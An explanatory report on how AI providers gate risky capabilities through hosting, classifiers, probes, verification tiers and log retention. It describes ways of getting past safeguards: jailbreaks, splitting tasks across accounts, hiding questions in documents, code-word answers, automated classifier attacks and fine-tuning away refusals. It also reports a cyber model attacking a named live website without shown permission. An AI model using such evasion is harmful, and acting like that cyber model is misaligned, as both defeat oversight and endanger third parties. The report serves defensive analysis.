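# Server-side and credential-gated access as safeguards against misuse of AI systems

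## What are gated AI systems, and what misuse are they meant to stop?

A gated AI system is one that people can use only while its provider allows it. The developer keeps the model, or a part the model needs to run, on servers it controls, or requires a credential to unlock a capability. ChatGPT and Claude are both offered to the public this way. Companies have commercial reasons for gating their systems, but a gate can also serve as a safeguard by blocking dangerous uses while leaving most people free to continue with harmless ones.

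Concerns about misuse have changed as models have improved. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the text generator GPT-2, warned of misleading news articles, online impersonation, spam and phishing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, adds cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Cases of AI-assisted fraud are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. The weapons risk is hard to judge because an attacker would still have to obtain the materials and work with them.

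### Weights, hosted models and APIs

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Loading the Meta model at its original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Even at that size, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the whole file can copy, run and alter it. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or training it further on new examples.

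Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a hosted model's weights stay on computers belonging to the provider or its cloud partner. Users send inputs and receive outputs through a website or an API, the interface that lets a customer's own software send requests. Each API request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Before returning an answer, the provider can look up the account, check what it is allowed to do, screen the text and keep a record.

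None of this happens when the model runs on somebody else's machine, because the request never reaches the provider, which has no account to close and no record to read. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. Together with Microsoft, it had disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but it has acknowledged the same problem with its own open-weight models. Its *gpt-oss model card*, released with two such models in 2025, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then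 be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Restrictions trained into a model's weights are included in every copy, but someone determined to remove them can soon do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. The developer can't recall the copies if it later changes its mind. The remaining obstacles, such as criminal law, the price of hardware and the difficulty of the crime, don't depend on the provider.

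### Identity proofing, authentication and authorisation

Suppose a security tester is paid by clients to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses, and she wants a hosted model to write working attack code. The provider blocks such requests from the public, so she applies to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities closed to everyone else.

The provider begins with identity proofing, checking that the applicant is the person or organisation she claims to be. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines, the service collects evidence such as an identity document, checks that the evidence is genuine and accurate, then opens an account and registers one or more authenticators to it. An authenticator is something the user possesses and controls, such as a password or a cryptographic device. The tester's API key does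 a similar job.

Authentication comes afterwards, at each login or request. Successful authentication shows only that the requester possesses and controls an authenticator registered to the account. If the tester leaves her key in a public code repository, a stranger who copies it can send requests as her. A provider can also authenticate users without any identity proofing, in which case it can recognize a returning account but doesn't know who opened it.

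Authorisation is the decision about what the authenticated user may do. NIST's *Glossary* describes it as a decision to grant access, typically automated by evaluating the subject's attributes. The tester's account might carry the attribute "verified security professional", which gives her access to attack code but not to answers about pathogens. The provider makes all its judgements about trust at this step, using attributes as a proxy for her intentions, though even a genuine passport is no evidence of what she intends to do.

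### Three layers of safeguard

Gates are one layer of protection among several. A policy-level safeguard is a rule about use, set out in terms of service, a licence or a law, and it works only to the extent that someone enforces it. A model-level safeguard is built into the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum divides these into measures that keep a model from having dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering its training data, and measures that train it to refuse. An access-level safeguard controls who can reach a model or capability, and through what interface. All three apply to the tester. The terms forbid her to attack a system without its owner's permission, the standard model is trained to refuse requests for attack code, and her approved account gives her access to a version that refuses less.

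Classifiers are harder to place. A classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. It could count as a model-level safeguard because it is trained to judge content, much as the main model is trained to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum puts classifiers in a separate category, "detection and intervention". In practice, a classifier belongs at the access level because its protection depends on hosting. Someone who copies the main model's weights to another computer also copies its learned refusals, which they can then train out, but the classifier stays on the server. The provider can also make the classifier strict for the public and looser for the tester, in which case it acts as a gate. The same applies to a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations instead of its text.

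Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add a classifier too. Meta publishes one called Llama Guard, and OpenAI tells businesses deploying gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to replicate the ones on its hosted models. A classifier helps a business that is worried about misuse by its customers, but it doesn't stop someone who runs the model at home and leaves the classifier out.

Developers usually use more than one safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the leading developers of closed models as relying on training, classifiers and enforcement of use policies.

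### What "misuse" covers

The word "misuse" runs together three failures, and different parts of a gate have to deal with them.

- Unauthorised use is use by someone to whom the provider never granted access, like the stranger with the tester's key. Identity proofing, authentication and authorisation are there to prevent it, and if they fail the provider can still cancel the key.
- Authorised misuse is harmful use by someone with a valid account or approval. The tester turns her attack code on a hospital. She is who she said she was, her key is her own, and her account permits attack code. What can still stop her is a narrower grant of permissions, a classifier, or monitoring of her requests followed by closure of the account. Much of this depends on telling a crime from a paid test by reading the requests, and the two can look identical.
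- Copying of the model happens when a thief takes the weights from the server, or when a customer collects enough answers to train another model on them, a technique known as distillation. Hosting and ordinary computer security protect the weights. Against distillation the provider has limits on how many questions an account may ask, and whatever it can detect in the pattern of them.

Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. They are mostly a form of authorised misuse, since the person typing them usually has an account. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users can also get past some screening classifiers by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

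The failures also differ in how long they last. A stolen key works only until the provider cancels it, while stolen weights work indefinitely and the thief can share them. Distillation produces an imitation that may be weaker than the original, but the provider cannot switch it off either.

### From staged release to structured access

AI developers began to argue seriously about withholding models in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only a much smaller version. In May it released a model with 345 million parameters (roughly, weights) and shared two larger ones with selected partners. It called this staged release, and wanted to give people time to study each model before the next came out. It published the full model's weights nine months after the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although partners at the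 Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. Readers had also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, so withholding it had little benefit. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and that motivated actors could build such models without its help.

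Staged release only delays the handover of a model's weights. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and offered the model only through an API, at first to a limited group (OpenAI, 2020). It gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. It reviewed each proposed application before launch, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it, and promised to cut off customers whose products caused harm.

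*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives a general account of the practice. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting round the restrictions. Shevlane argues that a model is both a tool and information that people can read and copy, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. In his view, publishing only some of the information, or selective disclosure, works less well because no selection enables only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, since its output was often offensive. Users couldn't do anything with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Shevlane also classes GPT-2 as selective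 disclosure, because the smaller versions were worse at every task, including harmless ones, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, so they address the unauthorised use and authorised misuse described above. They can be built into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that wants to prevent medical diagnosis can remove medical text from the training data, or it can vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose. Modification and reproduction controls address tampering and copying by stopping the user from altering the system, or building another version, in a way that escapes the use controls. Without modification and reproduction controls, use controls work only if the user is willing to leave them in place. Shevlane thought both sets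 could in principle apply to software on the user's own machine, but called that "an uphill struggle". Split models, which keep one part on a server, and keyed weights, which need a secret key to work fully, are attempts to do this.

The obvious objection to gated access is that it gives power to AI companies, which have products to sell. Shevlane answers in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model lets each person use it without giving anyone a say in how others do. The point about publishing seems right, but no government or independent body set the rules for GPT-3. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI decided for itself which applications to permit. Governments have since considered a role. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists structured access and compulsory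 staged release among US options, and warns that restrictions would hamper outside research and would not bind other countries.

In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues distinguished between releasing a component of an AI system, such as the model's weights, and people being able to use it, which complicates any simple contrast between open and closed models. Use also depends on money, hardware, technical skill, convenient interfaces, and whether the model suits people's purposes, for instance by working in their own language. They estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, even at reduced precision. People can use a hosted model through a chat window without such hardware, so it can give a capability to unskilled wrongdoers who could never have set up the downloadable model. But the cost of hardware is a poor substitute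 for a gate, because it does not distinguish a tester from a criminal with the same budget. People can also rent the machines instead of buying them, and small models need far less hardware. Some with 8 billion parameters already ran on a personal computer in early 2025.

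## What can a provider control when the model runs only on its servers?

The provider of a hosted model can intervene at several points between a user's request and the answer, but what it can stop at each point depends on how much it can see.

### One request, from login to review

Suppose the security tester sends a hosted model a request for attack code. The server first authenticates her, and the provider can turn her away if it has cancelled her key or closed her account. This only requires knowing which account sent the request. The server then applies a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account may send in a given time. To enforce it, the provider only has to count her requests, not read them. Rate limits slow down people who rely on volume, such as an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Someone with many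 accounts can get around the limit by spreading the requests among them.

An input classifier then scores the prompt, and from this step on the provider's systems process what the tester wrote. The provider can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model. It offers the same model to vetted organisations, with fewer restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request they are meant to block, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill.

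If the classifier lets the request through, the main model starts generating an answer, though its training may still lead it to refuse. A provider that hosts the model can also attach a probe to the model's internal calculations. Probes need little extra computing because the model has already done most of the work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while using the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

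An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that updates its score at every token and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. It can't take back what the user has already read. During testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so the code around a classifier needs testing too.

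Finally, the provider may store the exchange and review it later. The review comes too late to stop the tester's request, but it can reveal a pattern across many requests that each looked harmless, and the provider can then close the account. It is also the most intrusive step, because the provider's systems need access to stored prompts and answers, and in doubtful cases a person has to read them.

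### Filters on the user's machine

Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator that Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, came with a safety checker. This small classifier compared each finished picture with a list of mostly sexual concepts and withheld any picture that matched too closely. Users could switch it off by changing a line or two of the published code. The generator worked without the checker, and each picture was already on the user's computer when the checker ran. If the same checker had run on a server, users would have received only the pictures that passed.

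Updates to a downloadable model are optional. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for a later version of Stable Diffusion, but anyone who had the old version could keep using it. When a provider changes a hosted model, the change applies to everyone, because users have no copy of the earlier version.

A provider can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Soon after the launch, a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had also withdrawn Mythos 5, and restored it to a group of US organisations once the government approved, according to the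 announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A developer can't recall downloaded copies this way, though withdrawing a hosted model also cuts off every legitimate user.

Providers can loosen their filters just as easily. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

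### How well do server-side classifiers work?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write examples of both, varied them by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the results. The examples of permitted content help keep the classifiers from blocking harmless content just because it mentions chemistry. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

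Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most of the harmful questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need correct answers at many different steps, so a trick that works once is much less useful. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which the 405 attackers never tested, blocked over 95% of a set of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

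Further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a harmless document, or get the model to answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. Such attacks often make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the attacks a concern, because other versions might reduce the model's performance less.

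Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. It used more compute than the previous system, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the four systems. A "serious attack" is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

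| System | Serious attacks found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, compared with the older classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. Sharma and colleagues found that the older classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. On that basis, the final version would add roughly 1%, though the two papers didn't test identical systems. The final version also refuses only 0.05% of requests, including those it was right to refuse. However, the new design doesn't explain most of the fall from the 0.38% in the first paper, since the older type of classifier refused only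 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues tested it again.

The evidence on security is more limited. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Only one serious attack was found in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

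*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took hundreds of thousands of requests, sent from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned long before sending that many. UK AISI concluded that better classifiers alone may not stop such attacks, and recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

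Cybersecurity is harder to filter than weapons, because defenders and criminals ask for many of the same things. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block ransomware and other uses that mainly help attackers. They should also block "high-risk dual use", which includes breaking into systems with permission to test their security, until Anthropic has better ways to limit such help to people it trusts. They should allow most low-risk work and all ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known flaws. Because the classifiers can't separate these groups exactly, Anthropic sets them to block some harmless requests as well, which it calls a "safety margin".

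A wide margin interrupts users more often. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026). That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, across all the subjects Anthropic restricts. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, since one session can contain many requests, but it suggests a much more noticeable filter. The next version, Fable 5.1, also had a wide margin because it was better at hacking. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more interruptions than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

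Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than its predecessor. SC Media reported that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The attacking system had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. A public bounty of about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. Outsiders soon claimed more jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied one early claim was a real jailbreak. But the technique behind the export controls also emerged within weeks. A bounty that finds few jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about what a much larger public will find.

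By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The six-week delay in that headline was a separate decision about the initial training of a future model, made mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The release pause had already pushed back some launches. Anthropic is giving up revenue by waiting, which makes its claim that the classifiers fall short more credible. But the pause is voluntary,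 and Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough.

### Letting users have the results but not the model

The classifiers described so far have to handle anything a user might type. A provider can reduce that range by limiting what users can ask for. In August 2026, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans software for flaws (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A customer on the Enterprise plan chooses a code repository for Mythos 5 to scan and receives a list of flaws, each with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. Nobody outside Anthropic can send Mythos 5 a prompt through the tool or see its raw output. For help applying a fix, customers use the models they already have.

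Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, and that the risk is "much lower" if they can receive only specific outputs. It offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible for many kinds of misuse. Without direct access, someone who wants ransomware can't ask the model for it, and most jailbreaks require writing a prompt. However, a user could still hide instructions in the code that the model has to read.

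The argument is weaker for finding flaws, because a list of flaws is what an attacker needs. The report shows where the flaw is and how serious it is, and the patch shows what has to change. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of Fable 5's safeguards that people can sometimes use a public report or a patch to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It therefore blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. It also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but people scan with Mythos 5 precisely to find difficult flaws. An attacker would still have to turn the report into a working exploit, but could use another company's model to do so.

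Anthropic defends flaw-finding more broadly by arguing that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers disclose flaws responsibly. That is true when the researcher tells the people who can fix the software, but a Claude Security report goes to whoever ran the scan, and they might not tell anyone.

The risk of misuse therefore depends largely on whose code the tool scans. Anthropic says it scans "code you own", but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks. Ownership would be hard to establish from the files alone, because a company's repository usually includes open-source components that other people wrote, and a thief can upload stolen code. Proof that a customer controls the repository wouldn't establish ownership either, because anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository. A criminal with an Enterprise account might scan a popular open-source library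 and learn of a flaw that affects thousands of other organisations.

Anthropic has been more cautious about letting other companies build on its models in this way. Its *Cyber Verification Program* rules, updated in October 2026, let approved security firms apply to offer a "managed service", in which the firm's own staff use the model on a customer's systems and hand over only the finished report or patched code. Each service needs its own approval. A "constrained product" is closer to Claude Security, since customers use the tool themselves but can't direct the model or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for constrained products.

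### Monitoring when customers want nothing stored

Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider analyses prompts and answers as they pass through and then discards them, Help Net Security explains in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Input and output classifiers can still work because they need the text only for a moment, but the provider can't do the later review that UK AISI recommended strengthening. Without that review, it may miss an espionage campaign split into many small tasks across several sessions and accounts, none of which looks alarming alone. It may also miss a thief using a company's stolen key, who may be noticeable only because the account starts behaving differently.

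Anthropic gave reasons like these when it ended zero retention for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* bars its staff from reading the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

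The precautions weren't enough for some customers. Banks, law firms and drug companies may hold material that only certain people are allowed to see, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't among them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed a compromise. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would let customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems would analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. They would send any warning straight to the customer, whose staff would investigate, so nobody at Anthropic would have to read the data. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

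Warning the customer should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its key or an employee is misusing the model. Its security staff are better placed than Anthropic's to tell unusual work from a crime, though it would need enough of them to handle the warnings. But if the customer is the wrongdoer, the warning goes to the people it is about. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what would happen if a customer ignored a warning, or whether the system could link the parts of a campaign spread across several companies that each hold their own records. Anthropic would have less chance to catch a bad customer later, so choosing which customers to admit would matter more.

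The system was still unavailable in November 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic lets some customers keep zero retention, including eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program who use Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5. These organisations are vetted, but they use one of the company's most capable hacking models with fewer blocks than the public gets, and Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations to review afterwards.

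## How do credential gates decide who may use which capabilities?

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are one model with two sets of safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Fable 5.2, the public version, blocks or limits help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted users of Mythos 5.2 face fewer blocks. Outside those subjects, public users lose very little capability. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable 5.2's safeguards intervened.

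A vetted user's credential changes which requests the server lets through, but the model stays the same. This makes the gate cheap to run and easy to adjust, since Anthropic doesn't have to train a separate model for each group of customers. The drawback is that anyone who gets past Fable 5.2's safeguards is using the same model as a vetted security team.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

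At first, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting the first version, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later extended the scheme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the original Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models. The merged scheme kept the Cyber Verification Program name, and any security team can apply. Teams that do more than routine secure coding may need to apply because Anthropic's public models block "most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

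The programme has three tiers. All of them include the Mythos models, but Anthropic sets the safeguards differently in each.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Breaking into systems with permission, writing attack code | Testing critical systems with permission, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
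| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

Defense Access requires the least evidence. Anthropic asks an individual for a passport or other government photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. An organisation must also provide its legal name, address and business registration number. Every applicant must describe their security work. An independent researcher may therefore be able to use Mythos within days, with safeguards set for defensive work. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few dozen organisations.

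The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs one recognised proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such proof can still qualify if it registered as a business at least a year ago and publishes information about its services. It must also employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a client reference or a redacted document from a recent job. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

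Applicants for Specialized Access must show they have authority to test critical systems and must list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators only need to defend their systems.

The security tester from the earlier examples would need her firm to apply for Red Team Access, because individuals qualify only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover breaking into systems. Red Team approval covers only the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. To test a client's systems, the firm needs a separate approval for "external use", usually as a managed service. Anthropic now also accepts applications for the constrained products described earlier, but only for defensive work and with data retention switched on. It doesn't yet approve any product that lets customers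 prompt the model. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

These rules stop an approved firm from deciding for itself who else gets access, which would leave Anthropic unable to see who those users are. If firms could resell direct access, screening would be only as strict as the least careful firm made it.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

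- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with "stated malicious intent"

The last ban covers only people who announce what they are doing. The others prohibit the act itself, even for someone with a good reason. For example, a team with permission to test a power grid still may not use Claude to damage it.

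At the two higher tiers, an organisation must also attest that it carries out background checks and uses devices it controls, among other precautions. Anthropic is therefore relying partly on the honesty of the organisation it is vetting. It can enforce other rules itself, such as the limits of 75 and 25 users. Its developer console counts every administrator towards these limits, and if an organisation goes over, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

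Defense Access has special rules for API keys because a program can't show a passport or tap a security device, and a key that never expires may sit forgotten in old code for years. Until 15 December 2026, it permits only keys that expire within seven days. After that date it will stop accepting API keys, as the console already does for the two higher tiers. Anthropic recommends replacing them with workload identity federation, in which a customer's program proves its identity through the customer's own login system and receives a temporary pass. A thief has much less time to use a stolen pass, although automated attacks can do a lot of damage in a short time.

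Approval for cybersecurity does not lift restrictions in other subjects. A tester with Red Team Access faces the same blocks on dangerous biology as the public. Scientists who want advanced biology capabilities on Mythos 5.2 apply separately through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The separation makes sense because a good record in one field is little evidence that someone needs help in the other.

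### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to fix the flaws or to exploit them. Filters strict enough to stop attackers had also been obstructing defenders, so OpenAI proposed to use information about the person as well as the request.

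In April OpenAI added access tiers, and users who passed the most demanding checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller release of Mythos Preview that month. OpenAI wanted to reach many defenders and rely on verification to keep attackers out. It wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It also gave the model to American and British government evaluators, who could test its hacking skill and its safeguards.

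In May, OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared how the access levels handled two related requests. In the first, a user asked for working attack code to demonstrate a flaw that was already public. The standard service either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system had the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the code. In the second, the user asked to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to carry out the attack and tried it successfully on a practice server.

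The user in the example named a website but gave no evidence of permission to attack it. GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead anyway, so protection had to come from OpenAI's earlier decision to approve the user and its monitoring afterwards.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of how often each model completes advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

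The difference between 1.5% and 2.0% is small because Blue access removes the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests but leaves in place GPT-5.6 Sol's training to refuse the most sensitive ones. OpenAI had to train a different model to get a different answer. The test is a poor measure of Blue access's value for everyday defensive work, because OpenAI designed the test around requests that models tend to refuse. It also measures whether a model completes a request, not whether a real attack would succeed.

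Red access mainly gives users a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI said that the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A fuller version, released in June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse at finding flaws and writing reports about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the specialised model won every comparison, which doesn't match OpenAI's own results. As with Fable and Mythos, much of the dangerous skill is already in the public model, so the gate depends on users being unable to get around that model's refusals.

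The boundary between tiers has moved as well. In May, OpenAI said it still blocked credential theft for trusted users. In August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber complying with a request that GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused, to write a tool that reads protected browser data on a Mac without the usual permission prompts. A security tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could also use it on a stranger's computer.

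By late November 2026, OpenAI's programme looked much like Anthropic's. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue access but generally reserves Red for organisations. GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires separate approval even for Red members. Organisations using it through the API must connect from network addresses they have registered, so a stolen API key shouldn't work from a criminal's own computer. Members can't pass their access on to customers, but there is a partner programme for companies that want to build security products.

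What a user can do also depends on the model. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol. On the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red members do, and Blue members have the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue members on Astra too. Even after approval, the special access stays off until an administrator enables it, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then switch it on before making a request. Keeping it off most of the time limits what an intruder or a careless colleague can do with an approved account.

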